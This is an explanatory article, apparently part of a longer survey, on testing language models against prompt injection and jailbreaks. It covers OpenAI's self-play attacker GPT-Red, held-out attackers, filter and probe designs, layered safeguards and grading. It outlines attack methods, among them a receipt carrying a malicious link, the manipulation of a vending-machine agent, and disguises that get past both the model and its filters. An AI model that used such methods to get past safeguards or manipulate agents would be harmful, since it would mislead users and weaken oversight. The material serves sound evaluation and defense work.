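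Direct injections are easier to score. For example, if a developer instructs a model never to reveal a PIN, a short program can check whether the PIN appears in the reply. The attacker's and defender's rewards are often zero-sum in this setting.

For jailbreaks, a rubric measures how close the defender's reply comes to the most harmful answer possible. The attacker tries to raise this score and the defender tries to lower it. Wallace and colleagues added two filters to stop GPT-Red from earning rewards for trivial or unrealistic attacks. One rejects attacks that already contain the harmful material and only ask the defender to, for example, translate it, and the other rejects attacks that don't resemble a plausible conversation with a user.

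Most of the training scenarios add an opening for an attacker to ordinary tasks that OpenAI already used to train its models, so OpenAI can extend the scenarios as its models take on new kinds of work. The scenarios involve web searches, emails, calendars, code files and outputs from other software. In some, GPT-Red had an image generator and could submit only a picture. One of its attacks was a coffee shop receipt with a malicious web address in it.

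When GPT-Red's predecessors trained against a single defender, they often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Wallace and colleagues therefore used many defenders with different strengths, so that the attacker had to probe each one for its weakness. In an early run against nine fixed defenders, attacks that beat one model often failed against the others, which suggests that the attacker had tailored them to individual defenders.

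In a smaller experiment, Wallace and colleagues trained defenders against three attackers: a prompted model, a prompted model that could query the defender, and an attacker trained through self-play. The defenders that faced the self-play attacker improved fastest and became the most robust on held-out tests of direct injection.

### GPT-Red's results and weaknesses

OpenAI compared GPT-Red with people by replicating an arena from a 2025 contest, described by Dziemian et al., in which people attacked AI agents through indirect prompt injection. The target was GPT-5.1, and the goals and scenarios differed from those GPT-Red trained on. According to OpenAI's announcement, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for the human contestants.

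Not all of this gap comes from GPT-Red's training. GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, roughly matched the human contestants when it wrote a single attack without querying the target. It did much better once it could test its drafts. The target was also fairly easy, because GPT-5.1 came out before OpenAI began using attacks from GPT-Red's predecessors to train its models. (The paper dates this to GPT-5.2, the announcement to GPT-5.3.)

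The training seems to matter more on difficult tasks. OpenAI gave GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 the same ten data theft tasks against a coding agent, with three runs each. The two models made similar progress on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red kept finding successful attacks.

OpenAI also let GPT-Red attack an AI agent from another company, Andon Labs, that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red had only a description of the agent and a simulation to practice on before it attacked the live agent. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and to cancel another customer's order.

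Wallace and colleagues caution that GPT-Red isn't always better than human red-teamers, who may think of scenarios or whole classes of attack that it would never produce. This is likely because GPT-Red's training usually gives it a goal and a place to put its attack, so it gets little practice at finding where a system is exposed. A person attacking the library's assistant might notice that it also reads the notes borrowers leave when they return a book. GPT-Red would try the notes only if someone had included them in the scenario. OpenAI plans to keep using human and third-party red-teamers alongside GPT-Red.

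### Training and testing against the same attacker

After GPT-Red finished training, OpenAI used its attacks to train GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6 Sol's 0.05% failure rate on GPT-Red's direct injections, or one attempt in 2,000, is remarkably low, but the training and test attacks both came from GPT-Red.

Suppose the company behind the library's assistant hires one person to write malicious reviews. It trains the assistant on her first thousand reviews and tests it on her next thousand, and nearly all of the new attacks fail. The assistant may have learned to ignore instructions in reviews, or it may have learned to recognize her style. The score would be the same either way, and the difference would appear only when someone else wrote the malicious reviews.

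Wallace and colleagues tried to separate these possibilities by keeping various things out of GPT-5.6's training:

| Attacks | What was new to GPT-5.6 | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Direct injections by GPT-Red | The scenarios | 0.05% |
| Indirect injections from several held-out sets | GPT-Red's strongest attacks, some datasets, and all agentic coding tasks | From 11% to nearly 50%, depending on the set |
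| New attacks by GPT-Red in the arena replica | The scenarios | Under 4% |
| Human attacks from the 2025 contest | The scenarios and the attackers | None |

The results in the second row are much worse than the others, partly by design. For one of the row's sets, OpenAI measured how often each attack worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. The resulting failure rates therefore don't describe typical attacks, but they show that GPT-Red's best indirect attacks still worked fairly often on a model trained on the weaker ones, which can't be inferred from the 0.05% figure.

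The human attacks are the only ones in the table from a clearly independent source. GPT-5.6 withstood all of them, though the grader wrongly marked one as successful. But people wrote these attacks in 2025 for other models and had no chance to adapt them to GPT-5.6, so this was a static test.

The result may also depend on which model trained last. GPT-Red trained against models up to GPT-5.5, and GPT-5.6 then trained on GPT-Red's attacks. In the test, GPT-Red could adapt within each scenario, but it had not trained against the new model. In OpenAI's self-play experiments, the attacker's success rate dipped whenever the defender learned to resist a strategy, and recovered when the attacker found another. The 0.05% success rate may be one of these dips. OpenAI could check by training GPT-Red against GPT-5.6 and measuring again.

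The same doubts apply to GPT-6 Astra's results. OpenAI trained the model with the GPT-Red approach and tested it on the GPT-Red evaluations. Its robustness to indirect injections was 99.79% per query, up from 96.23%, so the failure rate fell to about an eighteenth of its earlier level. Astra withstood 99.99% of direct injections.

A held-out attacker removes the most obvious problem but doesn't make the test fully independent. If a developer builds both attackers from its own models, they may share blind spots. The developer also chooses the goals and rules for both. Repeatedly using the held-out attacker to choose between models gradually makes the test less independent. If a team trains a model in ten different ways and releases the version that does best against the held-out attacker, it has selected a model for beating that attacker, even though none of the attacks entered the training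 data.

### OpenAI's multiturn jailbreak test

OpenAI also has an adaptive test for jailbreaks, which it runs without production filters. The attackers use strategies from the company's internal red-teaming, and they can probe the model, react to its answers and escalate over a long conversation. The grader scores each response by how much it could help someone cause harm. OpenAI reports the worst case for a given attacker budget, so the model has to resist every attempt.

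OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well on this jailbreak test as its recent predecessors, particularly GPT-5.5. But it had become far more robust to prompt injection. OpenAI announced the same month that GPT-5.6 Sol had six times fewer failures on its hardest direct prompt injection benchmark than the company's best production model of four months earlier.

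The most likely explanation is that Wallace and colleagues used GPT-Red to write prompt injections for GPT-5.6's training. A model can learn to ignore an email that tells it to upload a password without learning when to stop helping a polite user whose questions gradually become more dangerous. It can reject the email's instruction based on where it comes from, but every message in the conversation comes from the user it is supposed to help, so it has to judge the content.

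OpenAI called the multiturn results "directional rather than definitive" because it was still changing the test. It also expected more random variation at high budgets, where the grader has to be as reliable as the model. Suppose a grader wrongly marks 1% of safe responses as harmful, and each scenario has 50 attempts with one graded response each. A model that never gives harmful help would still appear to fail in about 39% of scenarios.

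Two months later, OpenAI reported that Astra had improved on earlier models in this test. It described the attackers as held out and quite different from those used in training, and took the gain as promising evidence that the robustness generalizes. The gain is stronger evidence than the 99.99% on direct injections, because Astra had not trained against these attackers. But the attackers came from OpenAI's own exercises, so the test may miss whatever the company's red-teamers miss.

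### When the attacker fails

If an attacker fails, the model may be robust or the attacker may be weak. In a larger rerun of the conference scenario by Jain and colleagues, GPT-5.4 attacked Gemini 20 times and never got it to accept the paper. Opus succeeded 11 times out of 20, and Gemini, attacking a copy of itself, succeeded 15 times. A tester whose only attacker was GPT-5.4 would have concluded that Gemini was safe in this scenario.

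Even the same attacker can get very different results in different experiments. In another scenario, Gemini plays a merchant in a game, and the attacker tries to get goods for free. As the attacker, Opus lost all five contests in the main experiment, then won 10 of 15 in a later one. Luck is an unlikely explanation, because an attacker with a true success rate of two thirds would lose five in a row only about 0.4% of the time. Jain and colleagues warn that the models behind commercial services and their default settings can change over time.

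*RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) trained models to respond to a document containing a prompt injection as they would to the same document without it. On AgentDojo, a public benchmark of agent tasks, this reduced the success rate of static attacks, which don't adapt to the model, from 39.5% to 1.0% on the open model Gemma. Gemma's success rate on ordinary tasks fell only slightly, from 84.5% to 83.5%.

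Dhouib and colleagues then tried an adaptive attack with PISmith, a published program that optimizes prompt injections against a particular target. For most combinations of model and defense, the program's reward stayed at exactly zero throughout. The researchers did not count this as a second success for the defense, because "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness". They claim robustness only to static attacks and leave open whether the defense would withstand an adaptive one.

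This happens because such a program learns by comparing the rewards of its drafts and making the better ones more likely. If every draft scores zero, the rewards don't distinguish a near miss from a hopeless attempt, so the program has nothing to learn from. Suppose one draft in 10,000 would work. A run that tries 1,000 drafts has about a 90% chance of never finding one that works, in which case its last draft will be no better than its first. The result will then look the same as it would for a model with no weakness. A patient human attacker might do better against the same model, because people can often tell from a refusal how close they came.

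Partial credit makes this kind of failure less likely. GPT-Red's jailbreak rubric gives some reward for a response that is only slightly harmful, and the target's word probabilities can show progress before any attack succeeds. Dhouib and colleagues would have had to modify PISmith to get a more informative signal, which they considered outside the scope of their paper.

A tester can also check the attacker on a model with known weaknesses. More than a third of AgentDojo's static attacks succeeded against the undefended Gemma, so an optimizer that found no successful attack on it would probably be faulty. GPT-Red passes this kind of check, since it broke nearly every model it attacked up to GPT-5.5. Its failures against GPT-5.6 therefore can't be explained by general weakness, although GPT-5.6's training on its attacks may partly explain them.

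## Testing classifiers and whole systems

An attack can fail simply because the attacker is weak, and researchers ran into this problem with image classifiers years before ChatGPT. An image classifier is easier to test than a chatbot because it picks one label from a fixed list, and the label is either right or wrong.

### Robust accuracy

The standard measure for image classifiers is robust accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly under every change the threat model allows. In the most common threat model, the attacker can alter every pixel, but only slightly. For n images xᵢ with correct labels yᵢ, a classifier f and a limit ε,

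robust accuracy = (1/n) Σᵢ min over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of 1[f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ]

Here δ is the change the attacker adds to an image, and ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any single color value. The term 1[…] equals 1 if the classifier labels the image correctly and 0 otherwise, so the classifier gets no credit for an image if any allowed δ fools it. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, researchers usually set ε to 8/255. Color values run from 0 to 255, so the attacker can change each one by at most 8, which most people would hardly notice.

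A change this small can't turn a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog, so the correct label stays the same. A program can therefore score thousands of attacked images without anyone looking at them.

Attacks give only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and weaker attacks give higher bounds. The usual attack, projected gradient descent, repeatedly shifts the image in the direction that most increases the classifier's error, pulling it back whenever it exceeds the allowed distance from the original. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, identified two common reasons why it fails. The step size may be badly chosen, or the classifier may be so confident that the gradient rounds to zero, which leaves the attack with no direction to follow. Multiplying all of a classifier's output scores by a large constant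 can cause the second failure, making the classifier look more robust without changing any of its decisions.

Croce and Hein's remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks that need no tuning. Two are improved versions of projected gradient descent, the third searches for the smallest change that alters the label, and the fourth doesn't use gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four fail. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but one case, they found lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models it was lower by more than 10%.

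*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) used AutoAttack for a public leaderboard. It excluded classifiers that have zero gradients, behave randomly or run an optimization while classifying, because such designs often block standard attacks without making the classifier much more robust. If somebody finds a stronger attack on a listed model, the leaderboard also shows the lower robust accuracy. In 2021, the top CIFAR-10 classifier had 92.23% ordinary accuracy and 66.56% robust accuracy, so tiny changes fooled it on about a quarter of the images. According to *VanillaBench* (2026), RobustBench is still the most widely used benchmark of its kind, and robust models are still noticeably less accurate on ordinary images.

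AutoAttack varies how it searches for a change but always stays within the same kind of limit. Kang, Sun and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, had already questioned this approach in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019). They built a test called ImageNet-UA from attacks not used in the classifiers' training, four of them new, and found that existing defenses gave little protection. A classifier can do well against small pixel changes and still fail against other kinds of change. Developers now want held-out attackers for language models for the same reason.

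### Why language has no equally clean measure

*Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains why this definition doesn't apply to chatbots. Text has no natural equivalent of ε. One added "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence, and a chatbot's users can type whatever they like. Without a limit, it is unclear what counts as an attack. For example, if a user pastes in harmful text and asks the model to repeat it, the output is harmful, but the user has learned nothing.

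Success is harder to define for attacks on language models than for attacks on image classifiers, because somebody has to judge whether a free-form answer is harmful, and graders make mistakes. Searching for attacks is also harder, because a program can adjust a pixel slightly and measure the effect, but it can change text only by swapping whole pieces. Automated attacks on image classifiers outperformed people, whereas Rando and colleagues noted in 2025 that people still found worse failures in language models than programs did. GPT-Red has since beaten human contestants in OpenAI's replica of one contest. Companies also update their models and filters without notice, so two testers may unknowingly test different systems.

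Rando and colleagues also mention the more optimistic view that making a chatbot resist jailbreaks could be simpler than making an image classifier robust. The classifier has to give the right answer for every image, while the chatbot only has to avoid certain behavior, although it could do that by refusing everything. Rando and colleagues advise researchers who want to understand robustness scientifically to work on narrow problems with formal definitions. Text classifiers are a useful middle case because their input is as open-ended as a chatbot's, but their output is a label that a tester can compare with the correct one.

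### How long it takes to fool an injury classifier

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes tests of a text classifier at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. The classifier filtered the output of a story generator, which received three sentences of a story and wrote a fourth. The classifier had to reject the fourth sentence if it described a character being injured, and failed if it passed such a sentence as safe.

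The researchers first trained the classifier on about 166,000 labeled snippets based on fan fiction. They then ran three rounds of adversarial training, which means finding inputs that fool a model and training the model on them. Contractors wrote the first attacks by hand, and GPT-3 paraphrased them to produce more. In the last round, contractors used a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements. The table shows the average time contractors took to find a failure, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

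| | Before adversarial training | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 20 minutes (16–24) | 44 minutes (31–67) |
| With the tool | 13 minutes (12–14) | 26 minutes (24–29) |

Adversarial training roughly doubled the time needed to break the classifier in both rows. But the tool canceled out most of that gain. Contractors who had it broke the final classifier in 26 minutes, not much longer than the 20 minutes that contractors without it had needed for the original.

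The improvement would not have shown up in an ordinary test. Ziegler and colleagues collected about 100,000 new snippets without any attacker, of which 2,447 contained injuries. The original and final classifiers each missed 2 of these, and one intermediate version missed 3. With only two misses, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 0.01% to 0.3%, so a test of this size can't detect even a large difference between two good classifiers.

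All the versions also rejected about a quarter of the harmless snippets. This hardly affected the quality of the stories, because the generator could write another sentence. A chatbot can't replace a harmless question that its filter blocks, because the user still needs an answer to it.

Redwood Research's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, a follow-up from later in 2022, called the tone of the original announcement too positive. After about 40 minutes with the tool, one researcher had found an unmistakably gruesome sentence to which the classifier gave a 0.10% probability of injury. The contractors had mostly found borderline cases, because their instructions rewarded low classifier scores rather than serious injuries. The 26 minutes are therefore the time it took to find a borderline failure, so the table can't show whether training made the worst failures harder to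 find.

Redwood Research also suspected that the classifier had learned to recognize quirks in its attackers' writing, the same problem as training the library's assistant on one person's malicious reviews. Many contractors had reused a few simple tactics, and the researchers updated the classifier only once during the last round. More frequent updates might have forced the contractors to try other tactics.

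### Model size and computing power

Ziegler and colleagues used a fairly small classifier, with 304 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and suspected that larger models would do better. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues tested this in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2025). They turned two families of open models into classifiers, Pythia (7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (half a billion and up), and varied how much computing power the attacker and the defender could use.

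In the study's six classification tasks, models had to recognize spam, decide whether a film review was positive, judge chatbot replies for helpfulness and for harmlessness, check whether two passwords matched, and decide whether one word was longer than another. In a seventh task, chat versions of Qwen2.5 had to refuse harmful requests. Each attack added a short string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, to the input. One attack picked the tokens at random, and two others, called GCG and BEAST, searched for strings that worked. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the model had handled the example correctly beforehand, so they didn't mistake a lack of ability for a lack of robustness.

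Without adversarial training, larger models were not reliably more robust. On film reviews, GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters did worse than one with 124 million, and on word length, size made no difference.

Adversarial training worked much better. In each round, the researchers attacked the current model, added 200 successful or attempted attacks to a pool, and trained the model on a mixture of attacked and ordinary examples. On several tasks, the attack success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% after five rounds, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more computation overall, because each of their rounds required more.

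This robustness carried over to some new attacks. Models trained against GCG also resisted BEAST, a weaker attack. The larger models kept most of their robustness when the researchers inserted the string slightly earlier in the input than in training, but no model did when they moved it to the beginning. As in Kang and colleagues' work on images, robustness depended on how closely the test attacks resembled the training attacks.

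Howe and colleagues then asked which side gains more from extra computing power. They held the attack success rate at 2% and measured how much more the attacker had to spend as the defender spent more on adversarial training. The relationship was roughly

attack compute ∝ (defense compute)ˢ, with s below 1

For example, if s were 0.5, an attacker would only have to double its spending when the defender quadrupled its own. At every model size compared, the attacker could keep up with a proportionally smaller increase in spending.

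Larger models shifted the balance toward the defender, however, and Howe and colleagues suggest that defense might eventually win if this continues. That is a long extrapolation, since the largest models they trained against attacks had about 12 billion parameters. The comparison also covers how fast each side's compute grows, not which side uses more in total. The attacker needs compute for each example, whereas the defender trains the model once.

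### The filters around a chatbot

Developers use similar classifiers to guard chatbots. They differ in what they read:

- An input filter reads the user's message.
- An output filter reads the model's answer, often while the model is still writing it, and can stop it partway.
- An exchange filter reads the answer together with the conversation that led to it.
- A probe reads the guarded model's activations, the internal numbers that the model computes as it processes text. It costs very little to run, because the model has to compute these numbers anyway.

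In the example of the pupil who got a homework essay by asking for a speech in a school play, an input filter reads only an innocent request about a play, and an output filter reads only some paragraphs about photosynthesis. Neither text is suspicious by itself. An exchange filter reads both, so it has a better chance of detecting that the "speech" is an essay.

Two rates describe a filter's performance. Recall is the share of harmful inputs that it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags. Most filters give each input a score and flag those that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, so a developer can reach any recall by accepting a high enough false positive rate.

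In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) came close to this extreme with a prototype at Anthropic. They wrote a list of permitted and forbidden subjects (the "constitution"), had a language model generate examples of both, and trained an input filter and an output filter on them. About 183 active participants then spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get a Claude model protected by these filters to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for rewards of up to $15,000. Nobody submitted a jailbreak that answered all ten questions with at least half the detail of an unrestricted model. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which was too much for a commercial product.

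A later version, built to block help with chemical weapons, was much more practical. Anthropic reports that it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. It also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

### Rare attacks and false alarms

Even a very low false positive rate can cause many false alarms, because almost all requests are harmless. Suppose a chatbot receives 10 million requests, of which 100 are harmful, and its filter has 99% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate. The filter flags 99 harmful requests and about 10,000 harmless ones, so only about 1% of the requests it flags are harmful.

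In general, if a share π of requests is harmful, and the filter has recall r and false positive rate f, then

share of alarms that are real = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

This problem is hard to see on a typical test set, because a much larger share of its requests are harmful than in real traffic. On a test of 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, the same filter would flag 99 of the harmful ones and probably none of the harmless ones, so nearly every alarm would be real. Recall and the false positive rate can carry over from a test to real use if the requests are similar, but the share of alarms that are real can't, because it also depends on π.

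The false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.001% for half the alarms in this example to be real. A rate that low is hard even to measure, because a sample of 100,000 harmless requests would produce one false alarm on average, and a sample of 5,000 would most likely produce none.

How much false alarms matter depends on what the system does in response. A developer may accept false alarms that make 10,000 people out of 10 million rephrase a question, but almost certainly won't if each one closes an account.

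Some false alarms are deliberate. In 2026, Anthropic described how the filters of its model Claude Fable 5 sort requests about computer security into four categories:

| Category | Example | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) | Block, until Anthropic can better verify users |
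| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems | Allow many requests, block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Debugging | Allow, apart from false positives |

The blocked requests in the last two categories form what Anthropic calls a safety margin, which it made larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. A wider margin catches more of the dangerous requests near the boundary, but it also makes a false positive rate hard to interpret without knowing the policy behind it. For example, when the filter blocks a professional penetration tester who has a client's permission, it stops legitimate work but does what Anthropic intended.

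### Cheaper filters in two stages

One way to reduce false alarms is to check everything with a filter that uses little compute, then recheck whatever it flags with a better one. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, built at Anthropic. A probe screens all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to an exchange filter, and the system blocks a request if their combined score is too high. Out of 10 million requests, the exchange filter would check about 550,000 and the system would block about 5,000.

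The researchers compared this design with three others by paying people to attack all four. They classed an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the system to answer more than five of eight dangerous questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model.

| System | Attack queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 queries | Refusals in production | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
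| Input filter and output filter | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange filter | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two exchange filters in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Probe, then exchange filter | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The fall in cost is large and fairly certain, but the gain in robustness is less certain because the last row contains only one vulnerability. At the oldest system's rate, testers would find an average of 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The systems also guarded different Claude models, and the researchers changed the questions and rewards partway through.

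Cunningham and colleagues compare the new system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported by Sharma and colleagues. But Cunningham's own version of the older design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, so the new architecture can't explain most of the drop. The two intermediate systems had even lower refusal rates than the final one.

The rate of discoveries depends on who is looking as well as on how robust the system is. Participants in the bounty program found no universal jailbreak for the system with two exchange filters, but experts outside the program did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

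### Long and rewritten inputs

Filters can also fail when real inputs differ from their training data. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* reports tests of probes and other classifiers that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Researchers at Google DeepMind trained most of the probes only on short inputs, because training on long ones cost 22 times as much. They then tested them on several kinds of input, including prompts of up to about a million tokens that were mostly harmless code. The attention probe below is an existing design, the selected probe is one of the team's own, and Gemini 2.5 Flash is a full language model instructed to act as a classifier.

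| Error | Attention probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged ordinary short requests | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Flagged harmless security questions | 10.07% | 6.71% | 14.09% |
| Flagged ordinary long inputs | 0.0% | 1.23% | 0.7% |
| Missed short attacks | 9.98% | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Missed attacks in long inputs | 87.88% | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| Missed attacks spread over several turns | 35.91% | 26.25% | 13.51% |
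| Missed known jailbreaks | 2.40% | 2.41% | 8.74% |
| Missed rewritten attacks | 43.39% | 42.46% | 20.65% |

The two probes detect short attacks almost equally well, but the attention probe misses nearly all attacks in long inputs. It averages over the whole text, so a short harmful request among hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens barely changes the score. The selected probe averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest result, so a harmful passage affects the score as much in a long text as in a short one.

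Relying on the highest score causes the opposite problem. If each token had a one-in-a-million chance of setting off a false alarm, a ten-token question would almost never trigger one, but a prompt of 900,000 tokens would do so about 59% of the time. One of the other designs in the study caught every attack in long inputs but also flagged 82% of harmless long inputs, a failure that measuring recall alone would miss.

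The last row of the table probably understates what a determined attacker could do. The researchers call this test adaptive red teaming, but it was static, because Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each attack only once and got no feedback from the probe. They had tried a more complicated method that revised its attacks after each attempt, and it did not do significantly better. A stronger attacker, such as a model trained for the purpose, might do better.

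To choose thresholds and rank the classifiers, the researchers combined these errors into one weighted score. They counted a false alarm on an ordinary request ten times as much as a missed attack because attacks are very rare. On this score, the best probes came close to Gemini 2.5 Flash at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. A cascade, in which the probe decided the clear cases and left the uncertain 8% to Flash, had a lower error than either one alone, though the error bars are wide. A developer more worried about a single catastrophic miss would choose different weights and might end up with a different probe.

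### From the parts to the whole system

An attacker who wants dangerous help from a guarded chatbot has to get past both the model and its filters. Suppose 10% of attacks pass the model and 5% pass the filter. It is tempting to multiply these and conclude that 10% × 5% = 0.5% pass both. This is correct only if the failures are independent, meaning that an attack that beats the model is no more likely than any other to beat the filter. The general formula is

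share that pass both = share that pass the model × share of those that also pass the filter

A developer can't work out a system-level score from separate test scores for the model and the filter, because it depends on how much their failures overlap. For example, out of 1,000 attacks, 100 might get past the model and 50 might get past the filter. If the failures are independent, 5 attacks get past both. If all 50 that get past the filter are among the 100 that get past the model, the number is 50. If the two groups don't overlap, it is zero.

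The model and the filter often fail on the same attacks because one disguise can get past both. DeepMind's selected probe missed 8.58% of plain short attacks but 42.46% of the rewritten ones. The researchers had checked that the rewritten attacks drew harmful responses. Multiplying the model's failure rate by 8.58% would therefore have underestimated the risk from rewritten attacks about fivefold.

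Attackers can also create the overlap on purpose. *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2026) reports that standard attacks had a 0% success rate against a layered pipeline on one dataset, but an attack aimed at the pipeline's layers succeeded 71% of the time.

Sometimes, though, getting past a filter makes the model less useful to the attacker. Cunningham and colleagues took two attacks that disguise text from filters and measured how well Claude Opus 4 answered difficult science questions under each. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one attack and to 32.3% with the other. An attacker may therefore get past the filter but receive a wrong answer. The large gap between the two results suggests that other attacks might weaken the model less.

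Developers can reduce the overlap by choosing filters that make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of a probe and an external classifier were less correlated than the scores of two external classifiers, even though all had learned from similar data. Combining the probe with an external classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two external classifiers. A second filter that closely resembles the first adds much less protection than its own test score suggests.

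The most direct way to measure each layer's effect is to run the same attacks on the system as layers are added. Sharma and colleagues did this with a random sample of prompts from their red-teaming program. The attack success rate was about 16% for an unrestricted model (one without safety training), 14% for the safety-trained model, 2% with an input filter added, and 0.5% with an output filter as well. Safety training seems to contribute very little here, but participants had written these prompts to get past the filters, and had often changed the questions so much that even the unrestricted model rarely gave a harmful enough answer. In the team's automated test, which included only prompts that worked on an unrestricted model, attacks on a safety-trained model without filters succeeded 86% of the time.

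Testing the whole system can also expose faults that lie between its parts. One participant in Anthropic's program appeared to have found a universal jailbreak, but the output filter had correctly flagged the harmful text. A programming error, which no test of the filter alone would have revealed, still let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the filter flagged the text.

Developers still need to test the model on its own, because strong filters can hide a weak model. For example, SecureBio tested an early GPT-6.2 Astra variant without its biological classifiers, which showed how much the system's refusals depended on those classifiers and what would happen if someone bypassed them.

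### How severe is a jailbreak?

Even a system-level success rate counts a trivial success and a disastrous one equally. Sharma and colleagues illustrate one reason this matters. Many dangerous projects involve a long series of steps, and an attacker needs help with most of them. If a jailbreak has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer to each step, and we again assume independence, its chance of getting them for all ten steps of a project is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. An attacker with a universal jailbreak might get all ten, so a broad jailbreak can be far more dangerous than its success rate on single questions suggests.

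Anthropic has drafted a scale, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), for rating jailbreaks that unlock help with hacking. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Four scores determine the level:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have.
- Breadth is how many different tasks it works on.
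- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0 regardless of the other scores. Otherwise, the assessor adds up the four scores to get a provisional level. The assessor cannot lower this level but may raise it, for instance if the jailbreak has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software or if the developer has no quick fix.

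A grade can change while the model stays the same. A technique that takes a researcher months to find and is kept confidential scores zero for discoverability, but it gets the maximum score if somebody posts it online the next day.

Capability gain also changes over time. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found it that month, before any other tool could, the capability gain would have been considerable. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so a jailbreak that produced the same output would be CJS-0. A developer that records severity grades in its benchmark would therefore have to regrade old attacks as public tools improve, or the grades would become increasingly too high.

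## Deciding whether an attack succeeded

Severity grades and attack success rates depend on a grader's verdicts, and every kind of grader makes mistakes. When successful attacks are rare, the mistakes can easily outnumber the real successes.

### Five ways of grading

In most of the table's examples, a pupil has tried to get the library's assistant to write an essay on photosynthesis. The first four methods grade the assistant's reply. The row for a program that looks for a forbidden action uses the unwanted reservations instead, because that method only works if the assistant can act.

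| Method | How it decides | May wrongly count as a success | May wrongly count as a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | Searches the reply for phrases such as "I can't help" | A cheerful reply with no essay in it | An essay that opens with an apology |
| General model judge | Asks a language model whether the reply breaks a rule | A reply that sounds willing but says nothing | An essay disguised as a speech |
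| Rubric for the item | Compares the reply with points written for that request | An essay that covers every point but gets the science wrong | A good essay that takes an unexpected approach |
| Expert review | Has somebody who knows the subject read the reply | A confident answer whose errors the expert overlooks | A harmful reply on which the experts disagree, if the verdict must be unanimous |
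| Action check | Has a program look for the forbidden action | A reservation that the borrower did ask for | A reservation that the assistant attempted, but for a book already on loan |

Checking replies for refusal phrases takes almost no compute, but it counts every reply without one as a successful attack. *TRAP* (2026), a paper on an automated attacker, found that a keyword grader was more permissive than graders with rubrics, which required a more complete answer.

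A general model judge reads the whole reply, so it can recognize an empty one. It does best when the harm is explicit. *Say It Differently* (2025) reports that two such graders performed similarly on clearly harmful instructions but had blind spots elsewhere, such as persuasive misinformation. *MetaBreak* (2025) found the SORRY-Bench grader reasonably reliable but suggests that the end of a reply may influence its verdict too much. Small scoring conventions also matter. *TRAP* describes three published graders that count a jailbreak only if GPT-4 gives the reply the highest possible rating. If the program can't read the rating, it records the lowest one, so the attack counts as a failure.

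A rubric for a single request, like those in FORTRESS, shows the grader what a harmful answer to that request would contain, but someone who knows the subject has to write a new rubric for every request.

Researchers often judge other methods against expert review. *From LLMs to MLLMs to Agents* (2025), a survey of jailbreak research, describes a procedure in which four experts score each text independently, and the attack counts as successful if all four judge the text harmful. The survey calls this accurate but expensive and hard to scale. With four experts, a test with 40 scenarios and 100 attempts at each would require 16,000 readings.

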